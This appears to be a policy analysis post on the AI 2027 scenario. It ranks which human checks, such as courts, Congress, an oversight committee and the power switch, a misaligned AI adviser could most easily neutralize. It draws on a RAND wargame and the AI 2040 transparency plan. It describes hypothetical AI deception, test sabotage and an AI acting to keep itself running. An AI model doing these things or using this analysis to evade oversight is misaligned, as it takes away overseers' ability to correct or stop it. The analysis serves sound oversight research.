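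The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the least cautious users will decide how quickly AI spreads. It was replying to Narayanan and Kapoor, who had pointed to hospitals and courts that still rely on simple statistical tools. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, often without involving their hospitals. In another survey, 51% of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week.

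The team also argued that its scenario depends mainly on AI companies, the government and the military adopting AI. The Defense Department signed $800 million in contracts with four AI companies in the summer of 2025, more than a year earlier than the scenario predicted. The contracts are good evidence that officials will use AI early, but they don't show that officials will let one system into every part of the government. Buying from four companies makes that a little less likely.

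The two groups have since written a joint article in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, but they still disagree about the pace of change. One group expects AI to transform the world within a decade, and the other expects gradual growth. If change is gradual, courts and Congress would have years to respond, so speed would no longer be a common cause of failure, and the other three causes would have to explain much more of it.

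### How officials responded to an open attack

Researchers at RAND, a nonprofit policy institute, have tested how officials might respond to an AI that turns against people. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour runs of an exercise called "Robot Insurgency", which began in the spring of 2025. The players acted as the President's most senior national security officials, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

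In the first half, a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own were behind the attack. The agents are spreading around the world and taking over factories, and they don't communicate with anyone. In each half, the players have to recommend a response to the President.

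The groups had 11 to 14 players each, 50 in total. Seventeen were current or former government officials or staff, and the others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Everyone in one group had government experience.

The players' preferred response depended most on who they thought was responsible. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to be ready for a conflict over Taiwan. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to stop the AI from spreading. They couldn't do both. Every group also wanted to shut down dangerous systems, but the players thought the government had little ability to do this selectively. They wanted backup communications, a plan prepared in advance, and a much faster way to analyze unfamiliar AI models.

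These results are encouraging in that the players were willing to act. But they faced an AI that killed people and took over factories, which gave them an obvious reason to shut it down. Agent-5 does neither before it is replaced, and until then it is the most helpful colleague these officials have ever had. None of the players had to decide whether to stop an AI that they liked and that hadn't visibly harmed anyone.

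The exercise also had no role for Congress, judges, reporters or state governments, so it couldn't show whether they would have helped or got in the way. The researchers used it to collect ideas, not as a controlled experiment, and they made small changes to the scenario between runs.

Two of the findings are more worrying when applied to *AI 2027*. Since the response depended largely on who was to blame, an adviser who could influence that judgment could steer the response. Agent-5's warnings about Chinese weapons steer the military in this way in 2028. Some players also suggested relying on AI companies for quick analysis, because most of the experts work there. In the race ending, that company would be OpenBrain, and Agent-5 would probably do the analysis.

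Smith and colleagues expect the United States to develop its policy on advanced AI mostly in response to crises. That is a reasonable reading of how governments usually behave. Such a policy process would suit Agent-5, because the October leak is the only crisis it has to survive.

### Institutions that fail without a plot

Some writers think institutions could fail together even if no AI were working against them. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey argue that AI tools erode expertise, cut short decision-making and isolate people, and they worry about the effect on the rule of law, universities and the free press. If they are right, the same cause could weaken Congress, the courts and the press together, because Senate staff, judges' clerks and reporters can all come to depend on the same tools.

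*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, focuses on what happens when institutions no longer need people. Governments and companies serve human interests partly because they depend on human workers, taxpayers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, people lose influence that no law guaranteed them. These losses also reinforce one another, because economic power shapes politics and culture. As a small example, a strike by OpenBrain's researchers would hurt the company much less in September 2027 than in June.

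Neither account fits the scenario's timetable very well. Skills and habits usually take years to decay, but Congress goes from issuing subpoenas to relying on Agent-5 in about two months. Gradual decay could explain why the checks were already weak in October, but not why they had all failed by December. Without an AI coordinating them, the failures might also come at different times, so a court that still worked could make up for a newspaper that didn't.

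A slow failure could, however, be harder to stop because there would be no culprit. Officials who relied on an honest AI would still be forgetting how to do their jobs without it, and the AI would pass the questioning that exposes Agent-4 in the slowdown ending.

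## Which check would be hardest for a trusted AI adviser to neutralize?

A misaligned adviser like Agent-5 has a problem that an honest one doesn't, because it has to make sure nobody switches it off. How much trouble a check could cause it depends on five things:

- whether the check has information that the adviser didn't supply
- how many people the adviser would have to win over
- what happens if those people deadlock
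- whether the check can enforce its decision
- whether it can act within weeks

The table applies these tests to December 2027, when Agent-5 is already advising the government but people can probably still shut it down. Embedded evaluators don't appear in the scenario, so their row assumes OpenBrain has admitted some on terms like those AI companies offered in 2026.

| Check | Information of its own | Whom Agent-5 must win over | If they deadlock | Can it enforce? | Within weeks? |
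|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | Some, from probes and older AIs | A few company leaders | The AI keeps running | No | Yes |
| Press | Only if someone leaks | Every outlet that has the story | Another outlet can publish | No | Sometimes |
| Opposition-led congressional committee | Yes, from witnesses | The chair, or half the members | No subpoena | Only against witnesses, and slowly | It can hold a hearing |
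| Oversight Committee | Almost none since November | 5 of 10 members | The AI keeps running | Yes | Yes |
| Courts and state attorneys general | Yes, from both sides of a case | 2 of 3 judges on an appeals panel, or 5 of 9 justices | The lower court's ruling usually stands | Yes, until 2028 | Rarely |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes, within the company's terms | The leaders who let them in | Each can publish its own view | No | Yes |
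| Allied governments | Little | Dozens of governments | The AI keeps running | No | Rarely |
| People able to cut the power | None | The few who could give the order | The power stays on | Yes | Yes, in minutes |

No check passes all five tests. The safety staff and the evaluators know a lot but can't stop Agent-5. The Oversight Committee and the people at the power switch could stop it, but it can hide almost anything from them.

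How many people must agree to stop Agent-5 matters more than how many people oversee it. Suppose Agent-5 has a 90% chance of winning over each of ten people, independently. If any one of them could stop it alone, there would be a 65% chance that at least one still wanted to. If stopping it took six votes, as on the Oversight Committee, the chance that at least six still wanted to would be about one in 7,000.

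The committee could reverse the default, so that Agent-5's permission to run expired every month unless seven of the ten members renewed it. Four holdouts could then stop it, but the committee would have that many only about 1% of the time. A better voting rule can't do much for a group that an adviser has almost entirely won over, so it would help more to have some members the adviser hasn't reached.

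### Judges and the power switch

The courts would probably be the hardest check for Agent-5 to neutralize. In December 2027 it still can't talk directly to judges or state attorneys general, and only one of the 50 attorneys general has to sue to bring a case. Officials can take Agent-5's advice in private without explaining why, but a judge has to let the other side reply and usually has to give public reasons. A losing lawyer could challenge biased reasons on appeal.

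Appeals reduce the number of people who would have to be persuaded. OpenBrain could lose before one judge and still win by persuading two of the three judges on a federal appeals panel. In California's state courts, four of the seven supreme court justices would be enough. But Agent-5 wouldn't know in advance which appeals judges would get the case, and it would have to influence them without the private conversations that work so well on officials.

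Courts must wait for a plaintiff, so Agent-5 can neutralize them by harming nobody until it is too late to sue. *Youngstown*, the 1952 steel case, took 55 days, but the facts were simple and the government had already seized the plaintiffs' mills.

A lawsuit already under way would save a lot of time. California has been suing OpenAI since November 2026. If a similar case against OpenBrain had been before a judge when the memo leaked, the state could have asked for an emergency order within days. For lack of proof, the judge might still have refused to stop Agent-4, but could at least have let independent experts examine it.

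Cutting the power is much faster than suing, and nobody has to understand the AI to do it. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's data centers need 6 gigawatts at their peak in 2026, about the output of six large nuclear reactors. Nobody can hide machines that use that much electricity. Backup generators might keep some of them going for a while, but people could switch those off too. In December 2027, humans could probably still "pull the plug" on Agent-5.

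A short shutdown would also be fairly cheap. OpenBrain's computing costs $40 billion in 2026, and at that rate an unnecessary shutdown would waste about $110 million a day. Each day would also take a day off the company's lead over DeepCent, which is about three months in November 2027.

But the technicians who could physically cut the power know the least about Agent-5. One who did so on a hunch would probably lose their job, and OpenBrain would soon restart the machines. A lasting shutdown needs an order from company leaders or government officials, who talk to Agent-5 for hours every day. The AI Kill Switch Act would leave the decision with one of those officials, the secretary of homeland security.

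The switch also becomes less reliable over time. In November, OpenBrain gives Agent-5 more autonomy over power plants and data centers. By December, some copies run on separate machines for classified work, so no single switch would stop them all.

Agent-5 can neutralize the power switch in December just by keeping a few people from wanting to use it. That makes the switch a poor check on its own, but other checks depend on it. A judge can order a shutdown that OpenBrain's leaders don't want, but someone would have to cut the power to carry out the order.

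### When the leaders disagree

*AI 2027* suggests that the hardest check to neutralize would be a split among the people who control the AIs. By 2028 in the slowdown ending, the Oversight Committee controls aligned AIs that work throughout the government, industry and the military, and some of its members are tempted to use them to end democracy. Congress couldn't do much if all the AIs opposed it. But if the committee were divided, the AIs wouldn't all be working for one side, and "Congress could wield real influence".

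One dissenting member could start this process by going to the press or Congress. Congress would probably demand that a more democratic body, such as Congress itself, take control of the AIs. Once the conflict was public, more committee members might give way to avoid being seen defending the less democratic side.

According to the same passage, this could fail if ambitious members purged the dissenters, overruled them or bought them off with smaller concessions. During the 2028 election, the opposition candidate also publicly demands congressional control. The Vice President answers that Congress would be much too slow, and voters mostly accept this.

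A bigger problem is that the argument assumes the AIs obey people. Unlike Safer-4, the aligned AI in the slowdown ending, Agent-5 has a stake in which side wins. If the committee split over whether to keep Agent-5, members on both sides would probably ask it for advice, and it could help each of them in ways that kept it running.

A split among the leaders therefore helps against Agent-5 only if some of them don't rely on it. That was true in October, when the four members who voted to stop Agent-4 had heard the case against it from human researchers. By December, those members have probably been working with Agent-5 for weeks. A divided committee could still act in a day, which no court can do. But Agent-5 knows all ten members well and needs the support of only five to stay in operation.

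### Keeping some people independent

*AI 2027* lists three ways to use superintelligent political advisers without helping anyone seize power. The AIs should follow published principles when choosing what advice to give. Broad groups of people should share the same capabilities. And people should use the most powerful capabilities only while many others, helped by their own AIs, are watching.

In the slowdown ending, the committee puts the last of these into practice by opening the logs of every conversation with the AI to all its members, their staff and their AI assistants. The aim is to stop members from plotting against one another, but open logs would also make it harder for Agent-5 to tell officials different things, because a reader could compare what it told the Defense Secretary with what it told a senator.

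People could even do much of this reading without AI. If 100 officials each talked to Agent-5 for three hours a day, about 40 full-time staff could follow all 300 hours of conversation at normal speed. This is feasible because the officials can only talk as fast as people do, whereas nobody could read everything that 400,000 copies of Agent-5 write to one another.

These readers would see what Agent-5 said but not what it left out. They couldn't prove anything from one slanted conversation, but they might from a pattern across several hundred. The officials would have to let rivals read their private discussions, and many would refuse. In the slowdown ending, only committee members, their staff and their AI assistants can read the logs, so Congress and the courts would hear of a suspicious pattern only if one of those readers told them.

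The committee's other safeguard is to give both parties equal access to the AI. Both presidential candidates can have it write speeches. If the President gets advice on handling a crisis, the opposition candidate gets the same advice and can try to stop the President from taking all the credit. This is a sensible way to keep an honest AI from deciding an election.

Giving the opposition party equal access to Agent-5 would probably backfire. That party is the most eager to stop AI in October, and most of its members still can't talk to Agent-5 in December. Equal access would give Agent-5 hours a day with its most likely opponents. *AI 2027* warns that an AI could give one side's rivals advice that seemed helpful but was secretly sabotaged.

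It would be safer to have some reviewers who never used Agent-5. The government could reserve a few seats on the Oversight Committee for them, or require their approval before Agent-5 got more autonomy. They would be easy to find in 2027, because the public doesn't get access until 2028. They would also be slower and less well informed than their colleagues, who would find this frustrating. The outside researchers who help expose Agent-4 in the slowdown ending do roughly this job.

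Reviewers would also need computers that the AI didn't control. In June 2028 in the slowdown ending, American diplomats tell China that its AI, DeepCent-2, is probably misaligned, and offer tests to prove it. The Chinese have older AIs run the tests in their own data centers, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans suggest that DeepCent-2 sabotaged the tests, since it has effectively run security there. The Chinese had independent testers and tests designed by a rival, but they still couldn't trust the result.

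### Publishing the research

A more ambitious way to give people independent information is to publish almost everything AI companies learn. The AI Futures Project recommends this in Plan A, its July 2026 proposal to delay superintelligence from about 2030 to 2040. The project's *AI 2040* is subtitled "The least bad plan we currently know of".

A supplement, *AI 2040 transparency plan*, explains how "total research transparency" would work. Companies would do their research in special data centers that American and Chinese auditors could inspect. Anyone could ask to see the code, the prompts and the AIs' written reasoning. The model weights and some of the training data would stay hidden. To stop anyone from smuggling out the weights, only about one megabyte of data a second could leave the centers, and a free public database would keep a copy of it. People could also buy computing time in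 the centers to run their own experiments on unfinished models.

Under these rules, outside researchers could have repeated the noise test on Agent-4 in September 2027 without waiting for a leak, and Agent-4 would have had to fool everyone who chose to examine it.

Congress and the courts would benefit too. Officials who want advice about the newest models currently have to ask people at the companies they are trying to regulate, because nobody else has seen the evidence. The supplement also considers a case in which a company accuses a regulator of bias. Judges could read the research themselves to decide whether the regulator had been reasonable.

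One megabyte a second is about 14 billion words a day, so the public would still need AIs to search it. In Scott Alexander's summary of Plan A in Astral Codex Ten, AIs from other companies and countries watch each model, and people investigate anything suspicious. That should be much safer than having Agent-4 monitor Agent-5, as long as those AIs don't start working together.

Research transparency also wouldn't show what an AI adviser told a senator. In an interview for the 80,000 Hours Podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo said that people's conversations with AIs should stay private. The supplement would let safety researchers, but not the public, see some of them. Open research might have exposed Agent-5 before officials trusted it. Once they trusted it, catching it trading favors would still have required something like the committee's shared logs.

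The supplement compares total transparency with two weaker versions. It says that it wasn't written by security experts and that its estimates of how much would leak to secret projects are very rough.

| Proposal | What outsiders see | Share of new algorithms that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all the research | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Auditors' reports, with some parts removed | About 47% |
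| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing | About 14% |

By these estimates, moving from filtered to total transparency would leak another 20% of new algorithms, but oversight would no longer depend on a small group of auditors, whom a company or an AI might win over. The authors think this is worth it because they worry more about bad regulation than about secret projects. Under a fourth option, a ban on large-scale AI research, there would be almost nothing to leak.

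### What the critics say

Some readers of *AI 2040* think publishing so much would be dangerous. On the Alignment Forum, one pointed out that it is nearly the opposite of protecting AI research from hackers, and that nobody could undo it later. Another worried that people would use newly published techniques to make existing models with public weights dangerously capable. *AI 2040*'s main defense is that its plan would also limit how many new algorithms companies discover, but this defense holds only if the rest of the plan works.

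The supplement acknowledges that transparency could also discourage companies from doing research that would make them look bad, such as tests for misbehavior, because they couldn't keep the results private. OpenBrain's managers might not have allowed the noise test if the result would have become public the same day.

Other objections are about power. Séb Krier, who worked for the British government in 2018, argued that Plan A fixes too much in advance and leaves too little room for trial and error. He also objected to the devices that would monitor data centers. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that a slowdown would give people ten more years to experiment. It adds that the US government can already look inside American data centers when it wants to, and that the devices would give the public and other countries the same view. Such access would have mattered in the race ending,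 where the White House knows far more than anyone who might restrain it.

A reader of that exchange doubted that companies or governments would ever accept total transparency, because the financial and strategic incentives to keep secrets are too strong. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, replied that filtered transparency would also be compatible with it and that total transparency was not a "load bearing part". *Total research transparency would be nice*, a sympathetic critique, had called total transparency the "beating heart" of the plan. For keeping an AI adviser in check, the critique's description seems closer to the truth, since filtered transparency would return control of the evidence to a few people.

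The plan is also vague about what happens when people see the same evidence and disagree. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* discusses an example set in 2031, when a Chinese company finds a promising way for AIs to learn on the job. Everyone notices at once, and a frantic debate begins. The critique objects that the plan has no procedure for settling such a dispute short of destroying computing power. One of the plan's authors replied in the discussion of *AI 2040* that even a loose arrangement would be a big improvement on the present. That is probably true, but a deadlock would still favor whoever wanted to carry on.

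Even the people who wrote Plan A don't expect it to happen. They put the chance of it or something like it at 5–20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox, and Kokotajlo thinks the risk of catastrophe would be about 15% even if it did happen. The supplement predicts opposition from the leading AI companies and much of the executive branch. The same two groups keep Agent-5 running in the race ending, so they would have to accept the plan before they had an adviser like Agent-5 to give up.

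Plan A also keeps trusted AI advisers. Astral Codex Ten describes a future in which voters, politicians and journalists consult AI forecasters about which policies will work. But there would be many forecasters from competing companies, so an official who distrusted one could ask another, and outsiders could check how each company had trained its own.

### A ranking

This section ranks the checks by how much Agent-5 would have to do in December 2027 to keep each one from stopping it, with the hardest first.

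1. **Courts and state attorneys general.** Agent-5 can't talk to them directly or stop the other side from answering its arguments, so it has to rely on delay.
2. **The Oversight Committee, if it is divided.** It could stop Agent-5 in a day, but Agent-5 needs only five members and supplies nearly all the evidence they see.
3. **The people able to cut the power.** Agent-5 can't run without electricity, but it only has to keep a few leaders happy.
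4. **An opposition-led congressional committee.** It can question witnesses in public but can't order a shutdown.
5. **The press.** Agent-5 would struggle to silence every outlet, but none of them can publish what no source has told them.
6. **Embedded evaluators.** They may know more than any reporter, but OpenBrain's leaders can send them home.
7. **Allied governments.** Agent-5 has little influence over them and hardly needs any, because they have no authority over OpenBrain.
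8. **The safety staff.** The company was ignoring them before Agent-5 existed.

The courts rank first only if a lawsuit reaches a judge before judges start using Agent-5. That could happen if a state had sued OpenBrain before the leak. If the state started only after the leak and moved as slowly as California did against OpenAI, the case would begin in February 2028, when people had probably already lost control. Judges could be using Agent-5 by the middle of that year. The courts would then rank much lower, and the hardest check to neutralize would be an Oversight Committee where enough members had never used Agent-5 that they could force a halt.
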